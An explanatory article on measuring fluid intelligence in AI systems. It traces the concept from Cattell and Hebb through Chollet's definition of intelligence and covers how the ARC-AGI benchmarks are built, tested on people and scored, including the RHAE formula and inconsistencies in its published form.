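# Measuring fluid intelligence in AI systems, and whether benchmark gains reflect scaling

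## What fluid intelligence is and what a test of it must control for

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems with little help from prior learning. Crystallized intelligence, by contrast, is the store of learned knowledge and practised skills. The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced both terms in 1943 to describe differences between people. AI researchers have since borrowed them to ask whether a machine that does well in examinations can also solve new kinds of problems.

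The best-known tests of fluid intelligence in machines are the ARC-AGI benchmarks (a benchmark is a standard set of problems on which researchers compare systems). Chollet introduced the original set, ARC-AGI-1, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). It consists of coloured-grid puzzles that people can solve without preparation, and harder versions followed in 2025 and 2026. AI systems scored near zero on each version at first, and their scores later rose steeply. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024 and had passed 96% by early 2026. Researchers disagree about how much of the rise came from more computation, from training aimed at the tests, and from new methods. What such a rise means depends on what the test holds constant, a question that predates computers.

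### Fluid and crystallized intelligence in people

*Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) examines letters between Cattell, the psychologist Donald Hebb and George Humphrey of Queen's University in Ontario, which indicate that Cattell adopted Hebb's "intelligence A" and "intelligence B" and renamed them. Hebb had arrived at the two concepts, a fixed component and one that experience could change, while testing brain-surgery patients in Montreal. *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* describes a patient who lost a large amount of frontal-lobe tissue but scored about the same as before on the standard tests. Hebb reasoned that either the missing tissue made no difference to mental ability or the tests could not detect the difference.

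John Horn, Cattell's student, illustrated the distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence with a puzzle. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe. The others have two legs, and half of them go barefoot. How many shoes are in use? Someone who knows school algebra can let x be the number of one-legged patients and calculate x + 2 × (100 − x)/2 = 100. Horn imagined a boy too young for algebra, who reasons that half of the two-legged patients wear two shoes and half wear none, so the shoes must average one per patient. The algebra is crystallized and the boy's reasoning is fluid, but both give the same answer.

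Psychologists therefore look for problems where schooling helps little, and matrix puzzles became the usual choice. *Various sources of distraction during analogical reasoning* describes a typical item from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices: the test-taker sees a three-by-three array of shape patterns with the bottom-right one missing, works out the rules that govern the array, and picks the missing pattern from eight options. Raven's matrices date from the 1930s, before Cattell's terms, and draw on Charles Spearman's theory that a single general factor, *g*, lies behind success in all mental tests. Spearman distinguished "eductive" ability, which finds relations and rules, from "reproductive" ability, which recalls what a person has learned. The matrices measured eductive ability, and a companion vocabulary test measured reproductive ability. *The Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices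 in Healthy Children* reports that many psychologists now regard the matrices as the purest measure of fluid intelligence. Researchers still use them. In *The latent organization of white matter microstructure*, a study of brain wiring, participants had 45 minutes for 48 items and solved 64% of them on average.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests follow, treats fluid reasoning as one of a dozen or more broad abilities, with a general factor above them and narrow skills such as induction below. Psychologists arrived at this structure by factor analysis, a statistical search for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, so it describes how people differ from one another.

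### The item response curve

A percentage score does not rise evenly with ability. Psychometricians, who design and analyse mental tests, link the two by an item response curve, which gives the chance P that a test-taker solves a task. In the simplest version P depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%. It falls to about 12% when ability is two units below the difficulty, and to about 2% at four units below. The curve is symmetrical, so the probability is about 88% at two units above and 98% at four units above. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

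Suppose a test has 100 equally difficult tasks, and a system starts with ability four units below that difficulty and gains two units a year. Its expected scores in successive years are 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98. The yearly gains are 10, 38, 38 and 10 points, even though ability grows at a constant rate. Someone who saw only the scores might describe a slow start, a breakthrough and a plateau. Real tests mix easy and hard tasks, which spreads the rise in scores over a wider range of ability, but scores still change slowly near the bottom and top.

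Statisticians can't observe ability or difficulty directly, so they estimate both at once from the record of who solved what. They can recover only the differences, because adding ten to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. They also adapt the curve to the test. *A Psychometric Analysis of Raven's Colored Progressive Matrices* uses a version that allows for lucky guesses and careless slips, which matter in a multiple-choice test. With eight options, random guessing is right about 12% of the time. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 require a whole grid, drawn cell by cell, so guessing almost never succeeds. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) estimated the abilities of language models in this way from their results on formal proofs, with a separate curve steepness for each task.

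### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill

An item response model takes ability as given, regardless of how it was acquired. In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, centred his definition of intelligence on where a skill comes from. He identified two traditions in defining intelligence, one based on skill at particular tasks and the other on the capacity to take on new ones, and matched them to Cattell's crystallized and fluid intelligence. He complained that AI research kept measuring skill. Playing chess well is good evidence of a person's wider abilities, because the person must have learned it using abilities that would also serve for much else, but it is poor evidence of a program's, because the developers can supply the skill by other means.

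A system's makers can build knowledge of a task into it. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. Evans had worked out the abstract form of the problems himself and coded the solution, so in Chollet's view the intelligence at work was Evans's. Makers can also give a system large amounts of data. Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores situations with good responses and answers each new situation with the response to the nearest stored one. With enough recorded play, it could master any video game but would be no better at anything else. His real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of the game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, ordinary players took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

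Language models raise the same worry in another form, because they have learned from much of what people have written. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give the example of a model asked whether the points of a graph, a network of points and links, can be coloured with two colours so that no two linked points match. Two colours suffice exactly when the graph has no loop of odd length, so a model that knows this theorem can answer no as soon as it spots an odd loop. There is nothing wrong with knowing the theorem, but the answer then gives little information about the model's reasoning.

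Chollet's remedy was to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In schematic form:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ (skill reached × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience) ]

The average covers a chosen range of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope, and weights each task by how much the evaluator values it. For human-like intelligence, tasks unrelated to human life get a weight of zero. *Skill reached* is performance in new situations after learning has stopped. Chollet usually sets a threshold at which the system counts as having solved the task, and lowers the result for a system that reaches it only some of the time.

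For the other three terms, Chollet used algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. *Priors* are the share of the shortest adequate solution that the system already contains before it starts the task. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts, so knowing the world's capitals adds almost nothing to a system's priors for a task about grids. *Experience* is the information the system receives while learning, counted only where it is relevant to the solution and new to the learner. If a fast learner has what it needs after ten examples, ninety more of the same add nothing to its experience, but all hundred count for a slow learner that needs them.

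*Generalization difficulty* measures how far the solution lies beyond the simplest rule that fits the examples. In an example from Chollet's paper, the learner sees that the point −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and then has to classify −0.1, which is "true". The shortest rule that fits the examples is "true if above zero", which wrongly labels −0.1 "false". A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. A task where the shortest rule also works on the new cases has a generalization difficulty of zero and adds nothing to the total, however well the system performs. Chollet measures the difficulty relative to what the system's makers have already put into it. He calls the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met "developer-aware generalization".

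In an invented example, the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. System A starts with 400 of those bits, learns 300 from the examples and must work out the remaining 300 itself. Its priors are 0.4, its experience 0.3 and its generalization difficulty 0.3, so its ratio of generalization difficulty to priors plus experience is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. System B starts with 900 bits, learns 50 and works out 50, for a ratio of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05. Both solve the task and get the same score, but A is about eight times as intelligent on this measure. B's larger priors lower its ratio in two ways, by increasing the denominator and by leaving less to generalize.

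Later writers often restate Chollet's definition in terms of speed. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) gives it as the speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience, knowledge and structural priors that the learner needed. But Chollet's formula does not include time. It measures how efficiently a system uses information, and he lists time, energy, computation and risk as separate kinds of efficiency that others might add. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill, though it grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet himself claimed only to offer a useful definition among several possible ones.

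Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system. It depends on the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, which provably no general procedure can compute. It also averages over a range of tasks that may be infinite and over every course of training the system might go through, with weights that are a matter of choice. Chollet called it "generally impractical" to quantify prior knowledge and advised researchers to compare only systems with similar priors. ARC therefore tries to hold the hard-to-measure quantities constant instead of measuring them. It gives each solver the same few examples, uses tasks the solver should not have seen, and assumes only core knowledge priors, the basic notions people have from infancy, such as objects, simple geometry, small numbers and goal-directed agents. One weakness Chollet listed is that ARC does not quantify generalization difficulty.

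A raw score thus gives little more than the skill term of the fraction. If a company reports that its model solves 80% of a test but does not disclose the training data, outsiders cannot estimate the model's priors or experience even roughly. They would need to know what the training set contained as well as its size, because Chollet counts only the relevant part. Vahdati and colleagues report that larger models score higher within each version of ARC-AGI, but they cannot determine whether the cause is better reasoning or contamination, meaning exposure in training to the benchmark's tasks or to close imitations of them.

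ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version, roughly accounts for experience during the test by comparing the number of actions an AI takes in an unfamiliar game with the number people take. The score does not account for priors, and ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the games, also excludes whatever a model does internally between moves.

### What "scaling" can mean

People who credit rising scores to scaling may mean any of several things by "scaling". A language model is a program that learns to predict text. In work on ARC-AGI, "base model" usually means a model that answers without an extended reasoning phase. A reasoning model has had further training that leads it to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations (single additions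 or multiplications). Test-time compute is the amount used while the model answers a task. A harness is the software that feeds the model the task, keeps its notes or memory and passes on its actions.

The oldest meaning of scaling is using more training compute, with larger models and more text but much the same design. ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, calls this pretraining scaling and says it dominated from 2019 to 2024. It did little to raise scores on ARC-AGI-1, and base models still did poorly on that test in March 2026. Extra training compute normally comes with extra text, so in Chollet's terms it tends to add priors, to the extent that the text is relevant to the task.

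Scaling test-time compute means letting the same model write longer chains of reasoning, or try many answers and choose among them, with nothing entering the system from outside. Chollet's ratio has no term for computation, so a model that solves more tasks by thinking longer raises the numerator without increasing the denominator, and by that definition the gain is real. Vahdati and colleagues treat the cost of an answer as part of the evidence about ability, and ask whether a massive search during the test is intelligence or only a brute-force approximation of it. This is a disagreement about what efficiency should include, so it can't be resolved by test scores.

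Scaling can also mean more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, an automatic checker marks the attempts, and successful lines of reasoning become more likely. This uses training compute, but its main effect is to make test-time compute more productive. Comparing a base model with a reasoning model therefore changes both training and test-time compute, and a chart that plots scores against training compute alone can fail to show the effect of this training at all.

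Developers can also scale up task-like training data. ARC Prize Foundation describes a process in which developers ask a model to invent tasks in the style of the test and solve them, check the solutions automatically, train on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeat. This can produce millions of tasks, enough that few tasks on the real test differ much from those in training. Such a model resembles System B above, with priors close to 1 and little left to generalize. The foundation believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether by design or not.

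These kinds of growth overlap, because task-like problems can be used for reinforcement learning, which adds to training compute. A newer commercial model may differ from its predecessor in all of them and in its harness. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to hold some fixed while varying the others.

### Whether a human test carries over to machines

Even with all of this under control, a score on a matrix puzzle, or on ARC, may not measure fluid intelligence in a machine. The evidence that these puzzles tap something general comes from studies of people, in which those who do well on them also tend to do well on other mental tests, at school and at work. *AI Evaluation* (2014), a survey of the field, treats tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as constructs, which researchers infer from the pattern of results. An instrument that tracks a construct in one population need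 not track it in another. Chollet points out, for a different purpose, that people's results in running, swimming and sit-ups would correlate and suggest a general factor of fitness. A motorcycle would win the hundred metres but could not do a sit-up, so its time in the race would not be a measure of general fitness.

A task that draws on many mental abilities in people may not require them in a machine, as chess showed. In the 1970s many researchers thought that chess drew on the full range of human thought, which in people it does, and expected a champion chess program to embody planning, learning and the other abilities involved. But Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with methods that transferred only to similar board games. The item response curve also assumes that tasks are alike for people and machines, because it gives each task one difficulty for all takers. If people and machines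 find different tasks hard, there is no common scale on which to place them both.

Chollet agreed that existing intelligence tests fail for machines. He attributed this to test designers' unstated assumptions that test-takers have not practised, have no answers built in, and share roughly the same background. These assumptions hold well enough for people, but the tester has to enforce them for machines. The tasks must therefore be new to both the system and its developers, which a private test set can ensure. The test must also state which priors it assumes and include only those that people are born with or acquire very early. Two systems can then be compared fairly if they face the same range of tasks, aim at the same level of skill and start from similar priors. The more intelligent system is the one that needs less experience to reach that level.

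The reply deals well with the known ways of cheating, but it does less to show that a test with those controls measures the same ability in AI systems that matrix puzzles measure in people. Chollet himself listed the test's validity as not established and called his claims about what an ARC solver could do "highly speculative". He supported those claims by noting that human scores on similar tests predict success across human cognitive tasks, but the objection is that the same inference may not hold for AI systems.

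Both controls have also become harder to maintain since 2019. Chollet wrote that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it. Read literally, that rule excludes every large language model. A defender can answer that extra knowledge does not matter if it is irrelevant to the test, and ARC Prize Foundation maintains that prior knowledge does not help with ARC-AGI-1. But the foundation also concedes that a private test set protects novelty only if its tasks differ enough from the public ones, because a model trained on a dense sample of similar puzzles can solve them without much adaptation. The foundation also has doubts about the fluid–crystallized distinction itself. Reasoning models do well where they have ample knowledge of a subject and a way to check answers. The foundation takes this as a sign that their reasoning is tied to what they know in a way that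 human reasoning is not. If so, a high fluid score in one domain would predict less about a machine's ability in other domains than about a person's.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead adopts the human framework almost entirely. It defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores it across ten domains adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4, from 2023, scores 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 57%. The largest gain was in "on-the-spot reasoning", the domain closest to fluid intelligence, where the score rose from 0 to 7 points out of 10. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and one on adaptation, which is measured by a card-sorting test where the taker must infer an unstated rule from feedback alone.

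Chollet had advised against using human taxonomies as a strict template and against including crystallized abilities at all. Including them affects the totals, because general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics depend heavily on schooling and supply 29 of GPT-5's 57 points and 18 of GPT-4's 27. The validity objection also applies to the proposal. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), it is an open question whether the adapted items measure the same property in machines as in people, and the human research behind the theory cannot answer it. Some researchers who build on the framework now state this caution explicitly. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) pairs the reasoning domain with human fluid reasoning in its equations, but describes the pairing as a modelling convenience, not a claim that the two are identical.

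## How the ARC-AGI tests are built, tried on people and scored

Chollet asked for tasks that are new to both the solver and its developers, and that assume only core knowledge priors. The coloured-grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) are meant to meet those conditions, as are the small games in ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026), which come without instructions. The designers of each version had to decide how to make the tasks, who may see them, and how to check that people can solve them. For the games, they also had to decide how much credit to give slow solutions.

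### A grid task from examples to answer

An ARC-AGI-1 task shows the solver usually two to five pairs of grids. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Grids can have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives "objects fall down" as a typical rule. The invented task below uses that rule. Each digit stands for a colour, with 0 as the background.

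```
Example 1        Example 2        New input
0 3 0 0          2 2 0 0          0 4 4 0
0 0 0 0          2 0 0 0          0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0          0 6 0 0
0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0
                                  0 0 0 0

becomes          becomes          becomes
0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0          ?
0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0          2 2 0 0
0 3 0 0          2 0 0 0
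```

Example 1 fits more than one rule. The coloured cell may have fallen, or the whole grid may have turned upside down. Example 2 rules out the flip, because the shape keeps its wide part on top. It also rules out the idea that each cell falls separately, since the upper right cell would then have dropped to the bottom row. The remaining rule is that a shape falls as one piece until something stops it.

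The new input contains a situation that neither example shows, with one object above another. The 6 falls to the bottom row. The bar of 4s falls until it lands on the 6 and stays there, with its right half over empty space:

```
0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0
0 4 4 0
0 6 0 0
```

To get this far, the solver needs to know that objects hold together and do not pass through each other, which infants also know. It must also choose the size of the answer grid, which has five rows here, although the examples had four. An answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet's original procedure allows three attempts and tells the solver only whether each one was correct.

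### Weaknesses of ARC-AGI-1

Part of ARC-AGI-1 could be solved by brute-force program search, a method that involves little reasoning. A programmer writes a library of simple grid operations, such as rotating, cropping, recolouring or dropping objects. The computer then tries chains of these operations until it finds one that turns every example input into its output, and applies that chain to the new input. A library of 100 operations gives 10,000 two-step chains, which a computer can check quickly, but 100 million four-step chains and a trillion six-step chains.

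The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, used search to solve about 20% of the private tasks. A later analysis found that 49% of the tasks had been solved by at least one team. Chollet and colleagues infer that nearly half the private tasks may be solvable by search with enough computing power. However, no single program came close to 49%, and a program that combined them all would still have needed a way to pick the right answer for each task. Vahdati and colleagues attribute the tasks' vulnerability to search to shallow rules, since most tasks take only one or two steps of reasoning.

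Chollet and colleagues list several other faults. The public evaluation tasks were easier than the private ones, so a score on one set was a poor guide to a score on the other. Able people could solve over 97% of the tasks without much effort, which left no room to measure differences among them. The organisers also used the same 100 private tasks in every competition from 2020 to 2024 and gave out roughly 10,000 scores on them. Each point on the leaderboard was one task, so a team that changed its program and gained a point had learned something about a hidden task.

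### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

Chollet and his colleagues began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021. They kept the grids and the example pairs, so that existing software would still work, but wrote rules that are harder to find by search. Chollet and colleagues illustrate four kinds of difficulty:

- **Several rules at once.** In one task, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and fit each object into the hole that matches its shape.
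- **Steps that build on earlier steps.** The solver places objects one after another, and the position and direction of each depend on where the last one ended up. It is practically impossible to say where the tenth goes without first placing the other nine.
- **Rules that depend on context.** The solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of their outline determines which side.
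- **Symbols defined within the task.** Coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key. A rectangle with two holes gives the colour for every shape that has two holes.

The first three lengthen the chain of operations that a search program has to find. The last makes a ready-made library less useful, because the symbol has its meaning only within that task.

The designers wrote more tasks than they needed and used trials with 407 people to choose among them. Reviewers also compared the remaining tasks and removed a task if the same program would probably solve another one too. The designers then balanced the three evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them. Tasks that most people solved easily went into a public training set, which does not count towards scores.

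### What a solver meets in ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to act to find the relevant information, which is all available from the start in a grid puzzle. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and makes one move at a time. Apart from short animations after a move, nothing changes until the next move, so quick reactions do not help.

ARC Prize lists seven kinds of move. Four usually correspond to up, down, left and right. A fifth varies from game to game and may rotate or pick up an object. The other two are a click on a chosen cell and an undo. A separate reset command restarts the level. Each game uses only some of the seven, and the player can see which. The number of possible moves can still be large, because a click can land on any of 4,096 cells.

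The only instructions are that this is a game and the goal is to win. Players must work out the rules and what counts as winning. A player might discover that one key moves a block, that the block stops at walls, and that the level ends when the block covers a certain mark. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize Foundation set up its own game studio to make the games, which it calls environments, and asked the developers to use several mechanics in each one rather than scale up a single idea.

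The permitted priors are much the same as before and include basic physics such as gravity and bouncing. The developers may not use letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". The games have codes for names, such as ls20 and vc33, because a descriptive title might give away the goal.

To check that a new game differs from the others, the developers compare the lengths of programs that solve them. Suppose one program of 500 lines solves game A and another of 500 lines solves game B, so that together they run to 1,000 lines. If someone can write a single program of 500 lines or fewer that solves both, the games are probably too similar. In general, the pair fails if

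length of joint program ≤ ½ × (length of program A + length of program B)

This test is lenient if all the programs are as short as possible. A program that solves both games also solves the one that needs the longer program, so it must be at least as long as that game's shortest program. It can therefore meet the limit only if both games need programs of the same length and one program of that length solves both. In practice the test may catch more pairs, because solutions that people write separately are rarely the shortest possible.

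The developers also exclude levels that a player could win by luck. Software maps each level, with a point for each distinct state and an arrow for each move to the next state. It uses the map to calculate, or at least set bounds on, the chance that random moves will win. The foundation accepts a level only if random play wins no more than once in 10,000 tries. In a separate check, a million random moves must fail to beat any level after the first. The concern was realistic, because the two best entries in a 2025 preview competition explored as many moves as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination.

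The 1-in-10,000 limit evidently does not apply to opening levels, which serve as tutorials. The foundation calculates that random play beats the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries, and it accepts such lucky wins at that stage.

### Public, semi-private and private sets

Keeping the tasks secret matters as much as designing them well, because developers can train a system on any task they have seen. ARC-AGI-1 came with 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and 100 private tasks for competitions. In mid-2024 the organisers added 100 semi-private tasks for testing commercial models. These models run on their developers' servers, so the organisers have to send the tasks there, which creates some risk of a leak.

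The private tasks stay off those servers. In the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, entrants submitted programs that ran without internet access on four graphics processors for at most 12 hours. Each program faced 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks. Entrants could see their semi-private scores during the competition but learned their private scores only after it closed. Withholding the private scores reduced the leak of information through repeated scoring, which had affected ARC-AGI-1.

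ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public environments, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. That is more than four private environments for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. The public games are meant to show the format and are easier than the private ones for both people and AI. The designers deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, with few mechanics in common.

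The foundation made that decision because it believed developers had trained models on vast numbers of ARC-like puzzles. But outsiders can't check how different or how difficult the private games are, so they have to rely on the foundation's account and on the human data for the public games.

### How well people do

Each version of ARC-AGI comes with a claim that people can solve it. The evidence for this has improved since 2019, but some of it measures how many tasks at least one person can solve, and some measures how many an average person solves.

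The designers of ARC-AGI-1 tested its private tasks on two people, who scored 97% and 98%. The best estimate for ordinary people comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a study of 1,729 people recruited through an online work platform. The study covered all 800 public tasks. Most participants received five random tasks, and about ten to twelve people attempted each task. Participants earned $10, plus $1 if they had solved one task picked at random and described their solution adequately.

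People solved an average of 76.2% of the training tasks and 64.2% of the evaluation tasks when allowed three attempts per task, and 59.9% and 47.8% when allowed only one. On the evaluation set, about a third of participants solved every task they tried, and about a sixth solved none. Of the 800 tasks, 790 (98.8%) were solved by at least one person. Only about ten people tried each task, so a larger group might have solved the remaining ten.

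Some participants dropped out, including 242 of the 946 who worked on the evaluation set. LeGris and colleagues simulated the missing results, first as all failures and then as all successes, which gave averages for the evaluation set of 55.9% and 68.9%. They caution that the averages describe internet workers at a given rate of pay and could change with higher rewards or a different group. They think their finding that people can, in principle, solve almost all the tasks is more durable.

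For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in person, mostly in San Diego. They paid volunteers $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each correct task. Participants made 13,405 attempts on 1,848 test grids, many of which did not make it into the benchmark, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. For the tasks that were kept, the success rate was 66% over all attempts on test grids and 75% when results were grouped by task. People may do worse than this on the evaluation sets, because the tasks that most people found easy went into the training set. The researchers found no clear relationship between performance and any background factor they recorded, such as occupation or experience with programming and puzzles, and they take this as a sign that the tasks do not depend on specialised knowledge.

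ARC-AGI-2 includes only tasks that at least two people had solved within two attempts. If a task had several test grids, solving one of them was enough. People can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 because the designers removed the tasks people had not solved, but this does not mean that any one person scored 100%.

The trials for ARC-AGI-3 followed the same principle. Members of the public came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each environment they completed. They played each environment only once, for up to 30 minutes. ARC Prize counts only a first run because a second would partly measure memory. It reports 486 participants, 414 candidate environments and 2,893 attempts, with ten people assigned to each environment. An environment qualified if at least two of the ten completed every level without help. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

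The published numbers don't match exactly. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, released with the human data in April 2026, reports 458 participants. The totals in the foundation's paper work out to about seven attempts per candidate rather than ten. One reason may be that the foundation did not count attempts of 30 moves or fewer and excluded people who rushed through the games. Some had skipped the harder games to collect more $5 rewards from easy ones. The ARC-AGI-2 trials offered the same kind of reward, so they may also have understated what people can do when they persist.

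ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says "Humans score 100%," but this score applies to the panel as a whole. In the public games, 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended in a complete solution. All ten players completed the easiest game, r11l, but only two of 14 completed bp35. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half the players finished. The private games are harder, so people probably finish them less often.

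| Test | People tested | Average success | Solved by somebody |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public training set (LeGris and colleagues) | 783 | 76.2% of tasks, three attempts | 98.8% of tasks |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation set (LeGris and colleagues) | 946 | 64.2% of tasks, three attempts | 98.8% of tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 (Chollet and colleagues) | 407 | 66% of attempts on test grids, or 75% grouped by task | 100%, by selection |
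| ARC-AGI-3, public games (ARC Prize) | 342 plays | 42% of plays completed | 100%, by selection |

The averages are not directly comparable, because completing an ARC-AGI-3 game means beating six or more levels in a row, and a player who beats all but the last counts as a failure in the table. The averages do show how large the gap is between tasks that somebody can solve and tasks that most people can solve.

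The two-person rule also admits some games that most people can't solve. If one person in ten can solve a game, at least two of ten random players will solve it about 26% of the time. If one person in five can solve it, that rises to about 62%. A designer who submits many very hard games will therefore have some accepted. This is consistent with the claim that people can solve every game, but a person of average ability might never solve some of them.

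Estimates of how long people take are less consistent. The foundation says an ARC-AGI-1 task takes about 30 seconds and an ARC-AGI-2 task about 300 seconds. But Chollet and colleagues measured an average of 2.7 minutes, or about 160 seconds, for ARC-AGI-2. LeGris and colleagues found that people took over four minutes per attempt on ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, including the time to draw the answer. They used pauses between clicks in successful solutions to estimate thinking time alone, which was about 66 seconds for training tasks and 97 seconds for evaluation tasks. The studies used different participants and software, so they can't be used to determine how much harder ARC-AGI-2 is, but they give little support for the tenfold difference in the foundation's figures.

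### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

In the grid puzzles, a score is the percentage of tasks solved. The ARC-AGI-3 score, Relative Human Action Efficiency or RHAE (pronounced "ray"), also depends on how many moves the AI needed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the calculation, which has three steps:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)², up to a maximum of 1.15

environment score = sum of (level number × level score) / sum of all level numbers

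RHAE = average of the environment scores

A level that the AI does not complete scores zero, and an environment's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI completed. The human baseline for each level is the upper median among only the people who completed it. If five people finished, the baseline is the third-best result. If four finished, it is also the third-best, the slower of the middle two.

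The foundation squares the ratio of human baseline moves to AI moves because it considered the plain ratio too generous. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit instead of half. Early levels have less weight because they are easy and can sometimes be won by luck.

Suppose a game has five levels, so that the weights run from 1/15 to 5/15, and an AI plays as follows:

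| Level | Weight | Human moves | AI moves | Level score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (1.56 without the cap) | 7.7 |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 3/15 | 32 | 40 | 0.64 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 4/15 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 5/15 | 50 | stopped at 250 | 0 | 0 |

The AI scores 40.5% for the game, although it completed four of the five levels. Because it did not finish the last level, its score could not have exceeded (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 66.7%. An AI that was much faster than people on the first four levels would score 1.15 on each, which would give it 76.7% for the game, but this environment cap would reduce that to 66.7%.

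The AI's attempt at level 5 ended after 250 moves because the foundation stops an attempt at five times the human baseline. It does this to limit the cost of testing, which runs to tens of thousands of dollars for a leading model on the full set. It argues that the cut-off hardly affects scores. If the AI had finished level 5 on its 250th move, it would have scored (50/250)², or 4%, for the level and added only 1.3 points to its score for the game. The argument is weaker for early levels, because levels come in order and an AI that runs out of moves on level 2 can't earn anything on levels 3 to 5.

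The formula changed twice around the launch. ARC Prize added squaring and level weights to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit*, the software for running the games, on 9 March 2026. At launch the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported, and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize switched to the median baseline and the higher cap on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). If five people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 41 and 60 moves, this switch raises the baseline from 24 to 30, and an AI that needs 60 moves scores 25% for the level instead of 16%.

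ARC Prize gave two reasons for the changes. In at least one level, players could take the shortest route only if they made the right early choice, which they could not judge in advance, so the second-best result partly reflected luck. The old cap also penalised a single lapse heavily. A player who scores 1.15 on four of five levels and 0.81 on level 3 has a weighted total of 108%, which the environment cap reduces to 100%. Under the old cap, that player would have received 96%. ARC Prize put the overall effect of the changes at about half a percentage point for both people and AI. According to ARC Prize, a panel of three outside academics reviews its scoring methods in general terms but does not check every result.

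### Two inconsistencies in the published formula

The formula in the foundation's paper, min(1.15, human moves / AI moves)², applies the 1.15 cap before squaring, which would make the highest possible level score 1.15², or about 132%. But the accompanying explanation gives a range of 0% to 115% for each level, which is possible only if the cap is applied after squaring.

Most of the other evidence also suggests that the cap applies after squaring. ARC Prize's scoring rules allow a level score of "at most 1.15", and its software release notes describe an increase in the "per-level score cap from 100% to 115%". The confusion may date from the original cap of 1, when the order made no difference because a ratio above 1 is still above 1 after squaring. An AI reaches the current cap by using about 7% fewer moves than the human baseline if the cap applies after squaring, or about 13% fewer if it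 applies before. In the worked example, the order affects only level 1 and changes the total from 40.5% to 41.6%. No game can score above 100% in either case, because the environment cap still applies.

The paper is also inconsistent about the number of levels per environment. Its formula assumes five, but its design rules require at least six. In the human data, the public games have between six and ten levels each, so five is best read as an illustration. The calculation works for any number of levels because the weights follow the level number. The last level counts for less in longer games, falling from 33% of a five-level game to 29% of a six-level game and 18% of a ten-level game.

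### What an average person would score on RHAE

The baseline defines human performance as 100%, but an average person would score less. A pseudonymous forum writer, momom2, made this objection, complaining that the paper doesn't analyse how many people solve each game or what they score on average. Human data released later partly addresses this by listing how many people completed each public game and how far the best ten got.

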